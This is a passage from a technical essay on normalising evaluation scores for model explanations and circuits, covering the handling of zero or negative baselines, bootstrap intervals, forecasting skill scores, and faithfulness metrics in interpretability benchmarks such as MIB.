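Carton and colleagues set negative null differences to zero, which prevents the reversal but leaves a zero in the denominator. B's sufficiency is then 0/0, which ordinary numerical software evaluates as NaN. A's is a negative number divided by zero, which gives minus infinity, and clipping turns that into 0. If the averaging function skips NaNs, the text counts towards an explainer's score only when the explainer does badly on it. Comprehensiveness has the opposite problem, because any drop in output gives plus infinity, which clipping turns into a perfect 1. Zhao and Aletras use the same denominator, so code that follows either paper needs an explicit rule for this case.

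### Dropping, clipping and other treatments

For the earlier two texts and this comment, the A recoveries are 0.80, 0.00 and −0.15, and the B recoveries are 0.60, 0.02 and −0.02. The null differences are 0.90, 0.02 and −0.02.

| Treatment | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios, untreated | 2.80 | 0.89 | A |
| Drop null differences of 0 or below | 0.44 | 0.83 | B |
| Drop null differences below 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.67 | A |
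| Clip each ratio to between 0 and 1 | 0.63 | 0.89 | B |
| Use a denominator of at least 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.22 | B |
| Subtract only | 0.22 | 0.20 | A |
| Ratio of means | 0.72 | 0.67 | A |

Dropping examples restricts the result to texts that clearly raised the model's confidence. For the comment classifier, this excludes many harmless comments and few attacks, so the average mostly describes one class. The cut-off is also arbitrary, and moving it from 0 to 0.05 reverses the ranking in the table. An evaluator should fix the cut-off in advance and base it only on the null difference, so that every explainer is scored on the same texts. Dropping examples does reduce noise. When Waltman and colleagues left out papers less than a year old, the correlation between the two averages for research groups rose from 0.85 to 0.91.

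Clipping turns random errors into bias. Suppose an explainer recovers nothing on a text with a null difference of 0.02, and random masking moves the output up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. The explainer's ratio is 0.50 half the time and −0.50 the other half, which averages to 0. Clipping −0.50 to 0 raises the average to 0.25. An explainer that recovers everything would average 0.75 instead of 1, because its ratio of 1.50 would be clipped to 1. Clipping therefore makes good and bad explainers look more alike, especially on texts with small null differences.

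A minimum denominator biases scores towards 0. With a minimum of 0.10, an explainer that recovers the whole 0.02 on the second text scores 0.20. Raising the minimum moves the result from the mean of ratios towards plain subtraction. Once the minimum exceeds every null difference, all the scores have the same denominator, so the ranking is the same as under subtraction.

Subtraction alone adds none of these biases, but texts with large null differences dominate the average, and the result is hard to compare between models. The ratio of means also handles negative null differences sensibly, since they simply reduce the total. It fails only if the total is close to zero.

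Subtracting the baseline is usually enough to compare explainers on one model. The ratio of means is the safer main figure for comparing models, and an evaluator who wants each text to count equally can add a mean of ratios with a stated cut-off.

### Noise in the null score

A null score estimated from random orderings adds noise of its own. Suppose the evaluator scores $K$ random orders on each of $m$ examples, and the scores of random orders on one example have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the explainer's corrected scores across examples when the null scores are exact. The variance of its average corrected score is then

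$$\text{Var}(\bar g) = \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mK}.$$

With 100 examples, ten orders, $\tau = 0.20$ and $\sigma = 0.10$, the two terms are 0.0004 and 0.00001, so the random orders add only 2.5 per cent to the variance.

They can matter much more when comparing two explainers. The noise cancels if both explainers share the same draws, but separate draws add it twice:

$$\text{Var}(\bar g_A - \bar g_B) = \frac{\delta^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{mK},$$

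where $\delta$ is the standard deviation of the differences between A's and B's raw scores. These differences are often small because both explainers find the same texts easy or hard. If $\delta = 0.05$, the terms are 0.000025 and 0.00002, so separate draws raise the variance by 80 per cent.

Division makes the noise worse because the null score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the upper limit is fixed, the standard error that the random orders add to one example's normalised score $r$ is roughly

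$$\frac{1-r}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

For an explainer with $r = 0.40$, this is about 0.04 when $d = 0.50$ and 0.38 when $d = 0.05$. Sharing the draws no longer removes all the noise. The gap between two explainers on one example is $(S_A - S_B)/d$, so an error in $d$ changes the gap's size, but not its sign if the estimated $d$ is positive.

For the ratio of means, $\hat R = \bar g/\bar d$, Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, gives a standard approximation that in this notation is

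$$\text{Var}(\hat R) \approx \hat R^2\left[\frac{\text{Var}(\bar g)}{\bar g^2} + \frac{\text{Var}(\bar d)}{\bar d^2} - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(\bar g, \bar d)}{\bar g\,\bar d}\right].$$

The last term lowers the variance when explainers recover more on texts with larger null differences.

The approximation is poor when the denominator is close to zero relative to its noise. Franz points out that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no true mean or variance. In the worst case, when the numerator and denominator are independent and both vary around zero, averaging a thousand ratios is no more informative than taking one. Adding examples may therefore not stabilise a mean of ratios, but it does make the single denominator in a ratio of means more precise.

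### A paired bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To compare two explainers, the evaluator can do the following:

1. Put each example's scores for A and B, its null score and its upper limit in one row.
2. Draw $m$ rows at random with replacement, keeping each row intact.
3. Repeat the whole calculation on the drawn rows, including any exclusions and clipping, and record A's result minus B's.
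4. Do this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as a 95 per cent interval.

Keeping the rows intact preserves the pairing, so texts that are hard for both explainers do not widen the interval. If the explainers have separate random draws, the noise from those draws is already in the rows.

The bootstrap doesn't give a reliable interval for a ratio whose denominator might be zero. Franz describes an older method, due to Fieller, that finds every value of the ratio compatible with the data. If the average denominator is not significantly different from zero, the interval is unbounded, which correctly indicates that the data barely constrain the ratio. Any method that always gives a finite interval can be badly overconfident in this situation. Reporting the ratio only when its interval is finite can also make the stated confidence level wrong. The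 evaluator should report the subtracted scores instead.

### Skill scores in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have used the same formula for decades and call the result a skill score. Their null is a reference forecast and their upper limit is a perfect score. The reference is often climatology, such as the long-run frequency of rain on that date.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true belief. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

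The effect is largest when each forecast is normalised separately. Suppose it rains on 10 per cent of days and a forecaster believes that the probability of rain tomorrow is 30 per cent. Climatology, which always forecasts 10 per cent, has a squared error of 0.01 if the day is dry and 0.81 if it rains. Dividing her squared error by these numbers makes an error on a dry day count 81 times as much as the same error on a wet day. The forecast that minimises her expected ratio is about 0.5 per cent, far below the 30 per cent she believes.

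*Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, 1973) compares this individual skill score with a collective one, which divides once for a whole set of forecasts. Both are improper. The individual score can encourage considerable hedging (stating something other than one's belief), while the collective score generally encourages little and is approximately proper for sets of 100 or more forecasts. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) adds that the skill score stays proper if the reference score is a constant based on separate data.

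Propriety does not apply to explanations, because an attribution is not a statement of belief about an unknown outcome. The forecaster's problem arises because the denominator depends on weather she can't yet see. The evaluator of an explanation knows each text's null difference, and dividing by it when it is positive does not change which explanation of that text is best.

The incentive does carry over when someone tunes an explainer on an average. If A and B in the first table are two settings of one explainer, tuning on the mean of ratios selects B, which loses 0.20 on one text to gain 0.02 on another. As a useful counterpart to a constant reference, the evaluator can measure each model's average null difference on separate texts and divide all of that model's scores by it. This keeps explainers in their raw order and prevents any single text from having a tiny denominator.

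Another forecasting result applies more directly. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, shows that dividing by the reference system's score biases skill scores in small samples. For two equally accurate systems with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected skill score based on mean squared error is $1 - N/(N-2)$ after $N$ forecasts. It should be 0, but it is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred. The plain difference between the two scores has no such bias. Normalised infidelity is also 1 minus a ratio of mean squared errors, so estimating it from a few perturbations, drawn separately for the explainer and the zero vector, could make an explainer that is no better than the zero vector appear worse than it. Wheatcroft recommends reporting raw scores and bootstrapping their differences.

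### What to report

A paper that reports normalised scores should give:

- **Raw score:** the average before any correction, with the direction of the metric and the replacement value.
- **Null score:** its average for each model and class, the null explanation, the number of random draws and whether the explainers shared them.
- **Normalised score:** the upper limit, and whether the figure is a mean of ratios or a ratio of means.
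- **Share of blank maps:** a figure for each explainer, with the score that the evaluator gave to those maps.
- **Share of excluded or clipped examples:** the cut-off for exclusion, the share excluded from each class and the share clipped at each end.
- **Interval:** a paired interval for the difference between explainers, with the number of examples and resamples.

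## Scoring circuits relative to the empty circuit

Researchers who study the inside of a network score their explanations with nearly the same formula as normalised sufficiency, but these explanations select internal components instead of words. A circuit is a subset of a network's components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges) that researchers believe performs a particular task. In a language model, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLPs, which process each position separately. GPT-2 small, an early language model used in much of this research, has 32,491 edges.

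One well-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). The model is given a text such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive if the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and 0 if it gives them the same probability.

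An evaluator tests a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means replacing those components' outputs with values that carry no information about the input. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over a dataset, or, in what researchers call resampling, its output on a counterfactual prompt. A counterfactual prompt for the example might be "Sally gave a drink to", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. Ablating every component gives the empty circuit, which is the null explanation here.

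### The faithfulness ratio

The standard score comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, with a metric $m$ averaged over a dataset,

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the score of the empty circuit. Replacing $m(C)$ with $f(x_R)$, $m(N)$ with $f(x)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ with $f(\varnothing)$ gives the unclipped formula for normalised sufficiency. The only difference is that Marks and his co-authors average the metric over the dataset before dividing, so the score is a ratio of means.

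They also score the rest of the network with the circuit ablated. They call this score completeness, and it should ideally be 0. It equals 1 minus normalised comprehensiveness. *RelP* (2025) still reports both scores.

Marks and colleagues built circuits from features, which are directions in a network's activations that people can often interpret. On subject–verb agreement in a small model, fewer than 100 features explained most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. One circuit they diagrammed in detail has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

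Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has one of 2.5. If the empty circuit scores −2, faithfulness is 4.5/6 = 0.75. If it scores 1, faithfulness is 1.5/3 = 0.50. In practice, the empty circuit's score usually changes because the evaluator has switched to another ablation, which normally changes the circuit's score, $m(C)$, too. If $m(C)$ rose to 3.25 in the second case, faithfulness would be 0.75 again, even though both scores had changed.

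The empty circuit can score well below 0 because a counterfactual prompt often favours the opposite answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the same ratio and reports both end points for GPT-2 small. The last two columns below are calculated from those values.

| Task | Full model | Empty circuit | Faithfulness if $m(C) = 0$ | Share of the full model's score needed for 0.85 |
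|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 85% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Country of a capital | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 | 69% |
| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 | 30% |

The gender-bias task tests whether the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" rather than "he". Its counterfactual prompts replace "nurse" with "man", which pushes the model strongly towards "he". A circuit with no preference between the pronouns therefore scores 0.79, and one that reproduces only 30 per cent of the bias reaches 0.85, the level Hanna and colleagues aimed for. The score correctly measures how far the circuit moves the output from "he" towards "she", but it is a poor measure of how much of the original bias remains.

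Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the full network, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. Several attention heads have this effect in IOI. If the full network scores 4 and the empty circuit scores −2, a circuit that scores 5 has a faithfulness of 1.17. A circuit that scores −3 has a faithfulness of −0.17, because it performs worse than the empty circuit.

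### Zero gradients at the clean input

Testing every edge by ablating it separately takes one run of the model per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original, or clean, prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of a loss with respect to the input of $v$. The edges with the largest scores form the circuit. The counterfactual prompt plays the part of the reference input.

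The loss can be the negative logit difference or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence from the model's clean output suits any task because it doesn't require specifying right and wrong answers. But with nothing ablated, the model reproduces its clean output, so the divergence is 0. This is its minimum, so its gradient is also 0. EAP therefore gives every edge a score of 0 and cannot rank them.

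Unlike saturation, this happens however uncertain the model is. Switching from probabilities to logits doesn't help. If $p$ is the clean distribution and $q$ the current one, the gradient with respect to each logit is $q_i - p_i$, which is 0 for every token when the two distributions match. Rounding errors might leave tiny non-zero values, but ranking edges by them would be arbitrary.

The edges can still matter a great deal. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the first a probability of 0.90, and ablating one edge lowers this to 0.60. The KL divergence rises from 0 to about 0.23, but the change estimated from the gradient at the clean input is 0.

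Hanna and colleagues solve this with EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to the edges. It averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and counterfactual prompts, where the KL divergence is not at its minimum. In the two-token example, averaging over five equally spaced logits that end at the clean one gives an estimate of 0.17. The clean point contributes nothing, and using more points brings the estimate closer to 0.23.

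They compared the methods on six tasks, using five blends for EAP-IG:

- **IOI:** with the logit difference as the objective, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact ablation effects quickly passed 0.8.
- **Gender bias:** both methods exceeded 0.8 but trailed exact effects for circuits of up to 500 edges.
- **Comparing years:** EAP-IG led EAP by about 0.1 for small circuits.
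- **Country of a capital:** EAP-IG led by at least 0.2 at every size.
- **Subject–verb agreement:** EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed an essential edge from the input to the first MLP.
- **Naming a category:** with 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with the KL objective found a fully faithful circuit, while EAP's was only halfway there.

These tests show that a single gradient can be unreliable even when it isn't zero. They don't measure how much the zero KL gradient harms EAP, because EAP used the task metric. Averaging the gradients at the clean and counterfactual prompts did nearly as well as EAP-IG, falling behind only on subject–verb agreement. Most of EAP-IG's improvement over EAP may therefore come from including one gradient computed at an input other than the clean one.

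Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging a circuit by its overlap with a known one. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the nodes in the known IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.

### MIB and the area under the faithfulness curve

A larger circuit usually scores higher, so comparing methods at one size can mislead. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network's edges. They then combine the results into two scores. With $C_k$ as the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the edges and $f$ as its faithfulness,

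$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with the circuits' performance, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' performance is from the full network's, so 0 is best. If faithfulness stays near 0.9 at every circuit size, CPR is about 0.9 and CMD is about 0.1. If faithfulness stays near 1.4, CPR improves to about 1.4, but CMD worsens to about 0.4.

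If faithfulness never exceeded 1, the two scores would add up to 1 and rank the same circuits identically. But Mueller and colleagues also build different circuits for each score. For CPR they add the edges with the highest attributions, which favours components that help. For CMD they add the edges with the largest absolute attributions, which also includes components that hurt. On IOI in GPT-2, exact edge effects gave a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02. The same circuits could not have produced both scores, because a CPR of 2.30 implies a CMD of at least 1.30.

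The trapezoidal rule that Mueller and colleagues use weights the ten circuit sizes very unequally. The three largest circuits (20, 50 and 100 per cent of edges) get about 85 per cent of the weight, while the four smallest (up to 1 per cent of edges) get about 1.4 per cent. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of edges, so a method could do very well at the sizes people want to study and add almost nothing to its score.

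CPR also has a null score above 0, even though every faithfulness score in it is already normalised. The full network always has a faithfulness of 1, so a method that recovers nothing at any smaller size still scores 0.25, the area of the triangle under the faithfulness curve between circuit sizes of 50 and 100 per cent. Randomly chosen circuits had a CPR of exactly 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2. On arithmetic, EAP with mean ablation had a CPR of 0.35, only slightly better than random.

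The table averages each method's published scores over eleven combinations of model and task, and includes only the methods tested on all eleven. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
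| EAP, mean ablation | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Node attribution | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Random circuits | 0.72 | 0.27 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs ranked first on both scores, but several other methods ranked differently on each. The clearest reversal was on multiple-choice questions about colours in Llama 3.1, where node attribution with integrated gradients had the best CPR (1.87, against 1.00 for EAP) but a much worse CMD (0.33, against 0.09). Information flow routes, which compare activations without ablating anything, did worse than random on IOI in the same model.

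Mean ablation may look worse than it is because MIB tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation. EAP has an advantage when it uses the same replacement as the metric, just as an explainer does when its reference input matches the metric's replacement value. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this.

They also trained a small model to implement a known IOI circuit, so they could test the methods without relying on faithfulness. They measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others, where 1 is a perfect score. EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81, EAP with mean ablation 0.78, and EAP-IG with blended inputs 0.71. The benchmark's overall winner was therefore not the best at finding the known circuit, although this test used only one small model.

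A community competition later used MIB's area scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

### How the ablation changes the score

Kevin Wang and colleagues first described the IOI circuit in 2023 and reported that it recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2's logit difference. They replaced the outputs of nodes outside the circuit with averages, but only at the word positions that the circuit left out. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test with other reasonable choices. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, while ablating every word position or resampling instead of averaging lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below 0. The score also depended on how many prompts were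 used to compute the averages.

The same paper shows why no single ablation is correct. It examines a tiny network compiled from a known program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Three automatic methods that used resampling seemed to make mistakes when compared with the zero-ablation circuit, but they matched the resampling circuit perfectly.

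### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size. They used four tasks in pretrained language models and ten in small models with known circuits. Each circuit's faithfulness score was its negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. They judged which circuit was really better by how often each gave the full model's answer (or, for one task, the correct answer) on 100 other prompts, always with resampling. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on this second measure.

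The first experiment compared circuits made by swapping some of a known circuit's components for outside ones. With resampling, faithfulness misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of pairs on the four language-model tasks, and between 0.7 and 16.3 per cent on the others. On the year-comparison task, switching to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent.

The second experiment compared circuits found by automatic methods. Besides EAP and EAP-IG, it included ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks.

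| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Many of these errors are small. With resampling, the preferred circuit was worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. One prompt in 100 accounts for one point, so a different set of prompts might reverse some of the closer pairs. Chance is less likely to explain the largest errors. In the first experiment, the preferred circuit was worse by at least 5 points in 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on language-model tasks with resampling.

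The mean and zero columns are harder to interpret because the measure of real quality always uses resampling. Some of the extra misrankings may arise only because the two ablations disagree. The resampling column doesn't have this problem, but it still compares similarity of distributions with agreement on the answer, which are different quantities.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from outside it, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit can therefore score well because it performs well with the replacements. To test this, they restored some of the original outside signals in 100 persistent misrankings, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one combination corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts, which shows that the outside signals can determine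 which circuit ranks higher. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restoration can reverse any ranking.

### What normalisation changes

Geng and colleagues did not subtract or divide by an empty circuit's score, so normalisation did not cause these misrankings. It would not have corrected them either. Two circuits with the same model, prompts and ablation share the same empty circuit, so normalising keeps them in the same order, provided that the full network scores higher than the empty circuit. With negative KL divergence as the metric, $m(N)$ is 0 and faithfulness is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's divergence to the empty circuit's, so the circuit with the smaller divergence still scores higher.

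Normalisation would also have made little difference to the 87 per cent for the IOI circuit, which is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. With Hanna and colleagues' values of 3.80 for the full model and 0.03 for the empty circuit, the normalised score is still 0.87. Other ablations that remove the names should also leave the empty circuit's score near 0, so the large swings must come mainly from changes in the circuit's own score, $m(C)$.

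When a paper compares ablations, the ratio can hide differences in the circuit's behavior because it sets the empty circuit to 0 and the full network to 1 under each ablation. A circuit could score 0.75 with both resampling and zero ablation yet behave very differently under the two. A very low empty-circuit score can also make a weak circuit look good, as in the gender-bias task.

The ratio is still worth keeping because it gives a circuit that adds nothing a faithfulness of 0. If the full network scores 4 and the empty circuit scores 1, simple division would give that circuit 25 per cent. The ratio also puts logit differences and probability differences on a common scale, which a benchmark with several tasks needs. Publishing $m(C)$, $m(N)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ alongside the ratio, for more than one ablation, would let readers see whether a change in faithfulness came from the circuit or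 from the baseline.
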